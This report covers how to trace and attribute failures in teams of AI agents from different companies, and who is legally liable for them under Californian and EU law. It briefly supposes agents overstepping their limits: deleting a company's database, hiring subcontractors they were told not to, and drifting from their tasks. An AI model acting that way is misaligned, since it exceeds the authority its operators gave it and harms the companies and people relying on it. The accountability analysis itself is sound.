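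Tools for tracing failures are hard to score because the cause of a real failure is seldom known. Who&When Pro avoids this problem by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails, which has produced 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), uses failures that arose naturally. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a program on both sets of failures. It learns from labelled failures which wording distinguishes the decisive step from the others.

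| Method | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best result for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 from Who&When Pro | Not shown | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | 218 from TraceElephant | Not shown | 27.1% |

Some of the progress on Who&When came from better language models. When Deng and colleagues ran one of the simple methods from 2025 with a current model, it identified the exact step that caused the failure in 37.5% of cases.

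The fall from 90.9% to 27.1% matters more for companies because their failures occur naturally. RecordRoute had far fewer natural failures to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. A natural failure can also have several causes, whereas a failure created by inserting an error has only one by design. Language models also disagree about causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges given identical inputs and the same definitions of failure sometimes reached different conclusions.

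Good handoff records reduce the work of finding a failure's cause. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the handoffs, so the model reads only related steps in full. In the paper's four main comparisons, the method was 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than the best alternative and used 66% to 90% less text.

Even at 72% accuracy, a tool picks the wrong agent in more than one case in four. That is good enough to help engineers decide where to look first, but not to justify billing a partner for the failure. Patterns across many failures are more reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one agent team, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault. These tools also work from a single combined log, so companies that keep their logs separate will probably get worse results.

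### Testing a suspected cause by running the task again

A transcript can't show what would have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should test the claim by restoring the system to the moment of that event, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agents continue.

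Suppose the companies rerun the chair order from just before the sales agent's message, 20 times with each wording. If the chairs arrive late in 18 runs with "deadline: 2026-05-06" but in only 2 with "collect on 6 May", that would be strong evidence that the wording caused the delay. A single rerun would prove little, because language-model agents may act differently each time.

A restored system can behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them. Copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Once the experimenters saved that too, every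 state matched the original run.

The test used a fixed program rather than a language model, and the differences never changed the final grade. Still, it shows that investigators should compare a restored system with the original run, not just with other copies. In a team from several companies, each company would also have to save its agent's state and keep the old version of its model available, which it may be unable to do if an outside developer owns the model.

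### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define when an action causes a harm. By the simplest test, an action is a cause if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. This test fails when a second error would have led to the same harm. Say the supplier's agent wrongly cancels the order on Monday, and the carrier's agent would have wrongly cancelled it on Tuesday. The chairs wouldn't have arrived even without Monday's cancellation, so by this test the supplier's agent didn't cause the missed delivery.

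Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation deals with such cases by letting the investigator hold other facts fixed. Here, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the carrier's agent did not cancel. The chairs would then have arrived if the supplier's agent hadn't cancelled on Monday, so that cancellation was a cause.

Several agents can also cause a harm together. Suppose three checking agents all approve a faulty order, and two approvals are enough to send it. Changing one approval makes no difference, so a search for a single decisive step finds nothing, unless the change also leads a later checker to decide differently. Hana Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure each agent's part by how far it was from being decisive:

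degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this agent's action decisive. If one other checker had refused, the remaining two approvals would both have been necessary, so k is 1 and each checker's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The degree is 1 for an agent whose action was already decisive, and 0 for an agent whose action would have made no difference under any such changes.

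Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, based on what the agent could have known. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. A checker that reasonably put the chance of a faulty order at one in ten, and expected the others to approve, has a degree of blame of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.

### Dividing a loss with Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, can divide a loss among the agents, which degrees of responsibility can't do because they don't add up to 1. Each agent's share is the average amount its fault increases the loss when the agents' faults are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

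Suppose supplier A understates the weight of the load and carrier B skips a brake check. The overweight load alone would cause a loss of €10,000, and the worn brakes alone €20,000. Together they cause a crash that costs €90,000.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's fault, then B's | €10,000 | €80,000 |
| B's fault, then A's | €70,000 | €20,000 |
| Average | €40,000 | €50,000 |

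The two companies evenly split the extra €60,000 that arises only because both faults occurred. This split is debatably fair, but the shares add up to the total loss.

The accounts lead to different answers for the same events. The booking system could answer 1,000 requests a minute, and 50 retailers each sent it 30. Ending the overload would have required 17 retailers to stop, so one retailer's decision to stop is decisive only if 16 others also stop.

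| Account | Each of three checkers | Each of 50 retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm have happened without it? | Yes, so 0 | Yes, so 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/50 |

All of these numbers are correct. The degree of responsibility measures how close an agent came to deciding the outcome, while the Shapley share divides a fixed total. A company might want the degree of responsibility when choosing which checker to improve, but it needs the Shapley share to write an invoice.

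### Blame when agents act in sequence

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic studied teams whose agents act many times and respond to one another, as agents in a supply chain do. They base blame on how much better the team would have done if some of its agents had acted as well as possible while the others behaved the same. They found that Shapley shares of blame can penalize an agent for improving the result.

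An example shows how. Suppose the supplier packs late, and the carrier can send an early or a late truck. The order then earns these amounts:

| | Supplier packs early | Supplier packs late |
|---|---|---|
| Early truck | €1,000 | €0 |
| Late truck | €200 | €100 |

With an early truck, the order falls €1,000 short of the best possible result. The carrier alone could have recovered €100 by sending a late truck, and the supplier alone could have recovered the full €1,000. The carrier's Shapley share is the average of €100 and €0, or €50.

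If the carrier instead adapts to the late packing by sending a late truck, the order earns €100 rather than nothing, and the shortfall drops to €900. The carrier could not reduce this shortfall by changing its action alone. The supplier alone could recover €100, and recovering the other €800 would require both to change. The carrier's share of the shortfall is therefore the average of €0 and €800, or €400. This is eight times its share before it adapted, even though adapting helped the team.

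The Banzhaf index, a related measure, can assign shares of blame that add up to more than the whole loss. It gives each of the three checkers a share of 1/2, so they would be billed a total of €13,500 for a loss of €9,000. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned. Any company should check what behaviour one of these formulas rewards before adopting it.

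Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao proved a different kind of limit in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025). They call an agent responsible for an outcome if that agent could have prevented it, and they call responsibility diffused if more than one agent is responsible. If the supplier's and carrier's agents must both approve a departure, either could have stopped an overweight truck, so both are responsible. They prove that two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone. A larger group can choose which agent decides, but that agent must then decide alone.

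This result concerns the form of a decision and doesn't show that shared decisions are less safe. Two approvals may catch an error that one would miss. The companies have to weigh that benefit against the benefit of having one clear party to hold responsible.

### From a causal share to fault

All of these accounts depend on claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The companies observed only the €90,000 cost of the actual crash. If the supplier persuades the investigator that worn brakes alone would have cost €60,000 rather than €20,000, its share falls from €40,000 to €20,000. Each side therefore has a reason to argue for the version that lowers its share. The companies can't rerun the crash to check, though reruns can narrow such disputes when the failure is in software.

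A full Shapley calculation requires an estimate of the loss for every possible combination of faults, which means 8 estimates for three agents and about a million for 20. With many agents, investigators would have to group them by company or estimate each agent's share of the loss from a sample of the combinations.

Even an exact causal share doesn't establish fault. The crash would not have happened if the retailer hadn't ordered chairs, but the retailer did nothing wrong. A checker that approved a faulty order after a partner sent it forged documents bears the same degree of causal responsibility as one that never looked. To tell the two checkers apart, investigators need a standard for what each agent should have done, and causal analysis can't provide one.

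The companies can write much of that standard in advance. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles, such as whoever owns a system or approves an action, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single decisive agent afterwards. If the agreement requires the carrier to weigh every truck, an unweighed truck is the carrier's failure whatever the carrier's Shapley share, and the log only needs to record whether each truck was weighed.

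## Deciding who is legally liable for a joint failure

Once investigators know how a failure happened, courts still have to decide who pays for it. Suppose the truck that left 300 kg overweight, because the supplier's agent had left out the weight of the packaging, was heading for the retailer's store. The retailer's purchasing agent found the loading dock closed and redirected the delivery to the customer car park. The truck could not stop in time and hit a customer, whose medical bills and lost wages come to €60,000.

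### Whom the customer can sue

Three companies used the agents and three others built them, so there are six possible defendants. What the customer has to prove depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Against whom | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The carrier, supplier or retailer, and possibly the developers | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
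| Product liability | Mainly the developers | An agent was defective and the defect caused the harm, even if the developer was careful |
| Contract | A company that made the claimant a promise | The company broke the promise, and this caused the loss |

Her simplest claim is probably negligence against the carrier, which ran the truck and could have weighed it. She had no contract with the carrier or the supplier, so contract law matters more to the companies, for instance if the retailer wants the supplier to pay for lost sales. Shapira and colleagues also mention unjust enrichment, under which a court could make a developer give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense.

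No court appears to have decided a case in which agents from several developers caused a harm together, and Anita Srinivasan writes about such cases as something courts have yet to face. Companies may have settled some privately. In a well-known dispute involving only one company's chatbot, Air Canada's bot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

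### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, enacted by AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

The practical effect is limited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with this defence and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. Two business groups feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final law expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other parties' fault.

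In a Californian court, the carrier therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its routing agent chose the truck on its own. It could still argue that the supplier deserves most of the blame because the supplier's agent sent a misleading weight. The supplier could answer that any careful carrier weighs its trucks.

California's AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide liability among several companies, but the state's general rules partly do. In negligence cases, each company at fault is liable for all the economic loss, such as hospital bills, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. A court would still have to determine each company's share.

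### Who is liable under the EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. For the carrier's routing agent, these companies could be liable:

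| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The agent is defective |
| A company that sells the agent under its own brand | The agent is defective, as if the company had built it |
| The carrier | It built the defective agent for its own use, or substantially modified it without the developer's involvement |
| The developer of the underlying model | The model is defective and made the agent defective, and the agent's developer integrated it or agreed to its integration |
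| An importer or authorised representative, or a fulfilment company if there is neither | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| A distributor, and in some cases an online platform | It cannot name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

A carrier that only uses an agent it bought is not on this list, so the customer would have to sue it for negligence under national law. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

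One of the three agents could be defective under the Directive even though each did its own task. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that will be connected to it. A developer can foresee that other companies' agents will sometimes send incomplete weights, so a routing agent that never checks whether a weight includes packaging could be defective, even though the wrong figure came from elsewhere.

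The supplier's mistake would not reduce what the routing agent's developer owes the customer. If the sales agent was defective too, both developers would be jointly and severally liable, so she could claim the full €60,000 from either. The one that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A court could reduce her compensation only if she was partly at fault, for example by walking behind a reversing truck.

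### Evidence and presumptions

The customer can't see the agents' code or logs. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also take steps to keep trade secrets confidential.

Under the European Union's Directive, the court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these cases:

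- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the agent was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

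The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, which leaves a gap for teams of agents. A developer that never recorded its agent's handoffs has no records to disclose, and the Directive doesn't clearly treat that as a failure to disclose. The customer may then have to rely on the rule for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

Developers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A model developer has a further defence if it can show that the fault lay in the design of the agent built on its model. But a developer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, for instance in an update.

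### What the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or loss of data. They can't claim for professional data or for property used exclusively for work. The customer could claim for her leg, her lost wages and her bicycle, but the retailer couldn't claim for 400 crushed chairs.

Money lost through a bad deal is not covered either, which excludes many of the failures that agents are likely to cause, such as paying too much or ordering the wrong goods. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

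EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several look certain to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) records that Austria and Bulgaria still had no bill before parliament in November.

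A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so victims in a country that is late to adopt one may have to rely on the old rules for a while. Bulgaria's draft law would address this by applying the new rules retroactively. National laws will also differ in some respects. Finland, for example, will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

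The AI Act requires companies to take precautions, and regulators enforce it, but it doesn't give an injured customer a right to compensation. Its duties fall mainly on providers, which develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use one under their own authority. The Act has no special category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them.

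In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable. The dates below come from the European Commission's page and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for agents that deal with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and transparency duties for older systems that generate synthetic content |
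| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, such as education and justice |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are part of products under EU safety law |

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most of the EU AI Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that agents don't automatically count as high-risk. An agent that orders chairs or books trucks is probably not high-risk. If it were, the Act would require written agreements between its provider and suppliers about the information and technical help the suppliers give, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. A deployer that substantially changed such an agent could also become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

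Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these roles suit agents. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company has a clearly separate role. But the model's developer, the agent's developer and the deployer each know things about an agent that the others don't. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further and concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

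The Act may still help the customer indirectly. If its safety requirements applied to an agent and the developer ignored them, she could use the breach to have a court presume the agent was defective.

### When one agent hires another

So far, each company knew which other agents were involved. Suppose instead that the carrier has no free truck, so its routing agent searches an online directory and passes the job to a subcontractor's agent. No person chose that subcontractor. Srinivasan argues that three established doctrines are hard to apply to such a case.

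The component parts doctrine divides responsibility between the company that assembles a product and those that make its parts. It assumes the assembler chose the parts beforehand. The routing agent's developer never chose the subcontractor's agent, so a court would have to decide whether a company counts as the assembler of a product if it didn't know what would go into it. The EU rules raise a similar question, because a manufacturer is liable for a component if it consented to the connection. Building an agent that can connect to any other agent might count as consent in advance, but no court has said so.

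Agency law makes a principal responsible for what its agent does within the agent's authority. The carrier authorised its routing agent to book trucks, but perhaps not to hire subcontractors it didn't know. If the subcontractor's agent then hires another subcontractor, the carrier may not know who is working for it. A court could reasonably find that a company that lets its software hire subcontractors has authorised it to do so. Liability is harder to decide if the company had instructed the agent not to hire them.

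The law of joint wrongdoing is the best fit of the three because it can make several parties liable for one harm even if no one planned the combination. But the customer usually has to show that each company contributed, and she can't do that without a record of what passed between the agents.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to match existing legal doctrines to what an agent was doing when the failure happened. If the agent was only a tool, ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If it planned the work with its user, courts can borrow from the rules on independent contractors and professional malpractice. If it drifted from its task, they can use the rules for employees who leave their duties for their own purposes, along with strict product liability. Yao's framework deals with a person and an AI system acting together, so a court would have to repeat the analysis at each link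 in a chain of agents that hire one another.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can agree among themselves who will bear a loss, but under the Directive such agreements can't reduce what they owe an injured person. Suppose the customer collects €60,000 from the carrier for negligence. The carrier pays €12,000 a year for its routing agent, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. Even if the agent caused most of the loss, the carrier can recover only €12,000 from the developer and has to find the other €48,000 elsewhere.

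If the supplier had given the carrier an indemnity, a promise to repay any loss caused by a wrong weight, the carrier could pass on the whole €60,000, provided that the supplier could pay. Requiring the supplier to carry insurance makes it more likely that it can pay. The carrier has no contract with the subcontractor that the routing agent found online, so it has only its rights under general law against the subcontractor.

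The Directive lets a small software company and the manufacturer that builds its software into a product agree that the manufacturer will not pass losses on to the software company. This protects the software company from a claim that could bankrupt it, but also gives it less reason to find defects. The manufacturer should therefore test the software more thoroughly before signing.

Reed Smith advises companies to review their terms on indemnities, contributions and insurance. They should also settle who is responsible for security updates and who must share information needed to defend a claim. The duty to share information matters especially in a mixed team, where the carrier may need the supplier's logs to show that its own agent was not at fault.

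### Proposals for dividing liability

Suppose a court finds the carrier 50% responsible for a €60,000 loss, the supplier 30% and the retailer 20%, but the supplier has gone bankrupt and can't pay its €18,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full €60,000 from the carrier, which then recovers the retailer's share but not the supplier's. Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share, so the customer loses the €18,000.

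| Rule | Customer receives | Carrier pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | €60,000 | €48,000 | €12,000 |
| Proportional | €42,000 | €30,000 | €12,000 |

Some legal systems would split the missing €18,000 between the carrier and the retailer, but under the joint rule the customer would still receive the full amount. The rule protects her from a risk she could neither see nor control. The objection is that it can make a company pay for someone else's mistake and gives claimants a reason to sue the richest defendant.

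*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors in the US, supports a narrow joint liability rule for cases where two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a harm that can't be divided between them. This is partly because jurors shifted some of the blame from AI systems to their users, which costs the victim money if the user can't pay. The results also suggest that jurors would not invent fault by an innocent deployer just to get the victim paid. Real juries may behave differently. Nevada and Oregon provide precedents for a narrow rule, since they generally use proportional liability but keep joint liability for some environmental harms.

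Under proportional liability, each company pays according to its own share of the fault, so a careful company has less to fear from a careless partner. This requires fairly accurate shares, which the companies are likely to dispute. It also leaves the victim without full compensation when nobody can identify one of the companies, which is a serious problem in the open tier.

Srinivasan raises a third option, which is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This gives the victim an obvious defendant and gives that developer a reason to build agents that choose their partners carefully. The presumption works well if one agent hands out all the tasks. In the chair order, no agent did, so the companies would argue about which of them was coordinating.

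Srinivasan wants regulators to require handoff records. These would make all the other rules work better and close the gap in the EU's disclosure rule, though they would not decide who pays. Keeping the records would burden small developers most, so a regulator might begin by requiring them for agents that can cause physical harm or move large sums.

When a joint failure injures outsiders, the best approach seems to be joint liability towards the victim, with the companies then splitting the damages proportionally among themselves. The companies chose to connect their agents, and they can insure against a partner's bankruptcy or demand a deposit from it, while the victim can do neither. For disputes between companies that have signed a contract, there is much less reason to depart from the terms they agreed.

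### Whether existing law is enough

Courts may not need new rules if they can adapt existing ones. Chesterman (2026) argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. The car park example supports this. Carriers had a duty not to overload trucks long before AI, and a court doesn't need a theory of AI agents to find that nobody weighed this truck. The tribunal in the Air Canada case also didn't need a new law to reach its decision.

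The same argument divides the European Parliament. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply is incomplete because the AI Act regulates companies' conduct but doesn't compensate victims.

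Rossini (2026) says in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain, especially in the liability of model developers. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a harder problem on platforms where thousands of agents interact. An agent there may pick up a harmful strategy from the others, so nobody can trace the harm to any one principal's choice.

Existing law therefore seems adequate when someone is physically injured and at least one identifiable company had a clear duty to prevent it. It is much less adequate for purely financial losses between strangers, and for harm that many agents cause together when each behaved reasonably.

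### Holding the team itself liable

If nobody in particular is to blame, a court could in theory hold the whole team liable. The philosopher Christian List argues that some groups are agents in their own right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he gives three conditions: the group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not.

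List is interested in responsibility gaps, where a harm can't be traced to any person's actions. The law already fills some of these gaps for companies, since a court can make a corporation pay even if no employee or director is personally liable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes this as evidence that legal systems could develop similar structures for collectives of AI agents. List is more cautious and calls corporations a template, but says that not everything carries over.

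A court can punish a corporation by taking its assets, but this may not work for a team of agents, which normally has none. The agents' owners would have to pay into a fund or buy insurance before the team started work. The money would then come from the owners, and a law could require them to provide it without treating the team as an agent in its own right.

The three agents in the chair order would probably fail List's test anyway. They exchange information and act, but they serve three companies with different goals and have no aim as a group. A team that one hospital sets up to build a diagnostic system has a better claim to be a group agent, but the idea is less useful there because the hospital is already an obvious defendant.

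Critics also worry that holding AI systems responsible would let people escape responsibility. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" blurs the difference between running without supervision and being a moral agent. When an agent deletes a company's database, people designed its training, set its permissions and approved its use, and blaming the agent hides those decisions. Their objection applies to any version of List's theory that replaces human liability, though they do not discuss the theory themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that companies which profit from AI might use legal personhood for AI to avoid paying for the harm it does.

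List could reply that corporate liability doesn't protect a manager who commits fraud, and that making a team liable need not protect its owners. That is fair only if the law also keeps the owners liable. Otherwise, the three companies could put their agents into a team with €1,000 in its account, and the customer could sue only the team.
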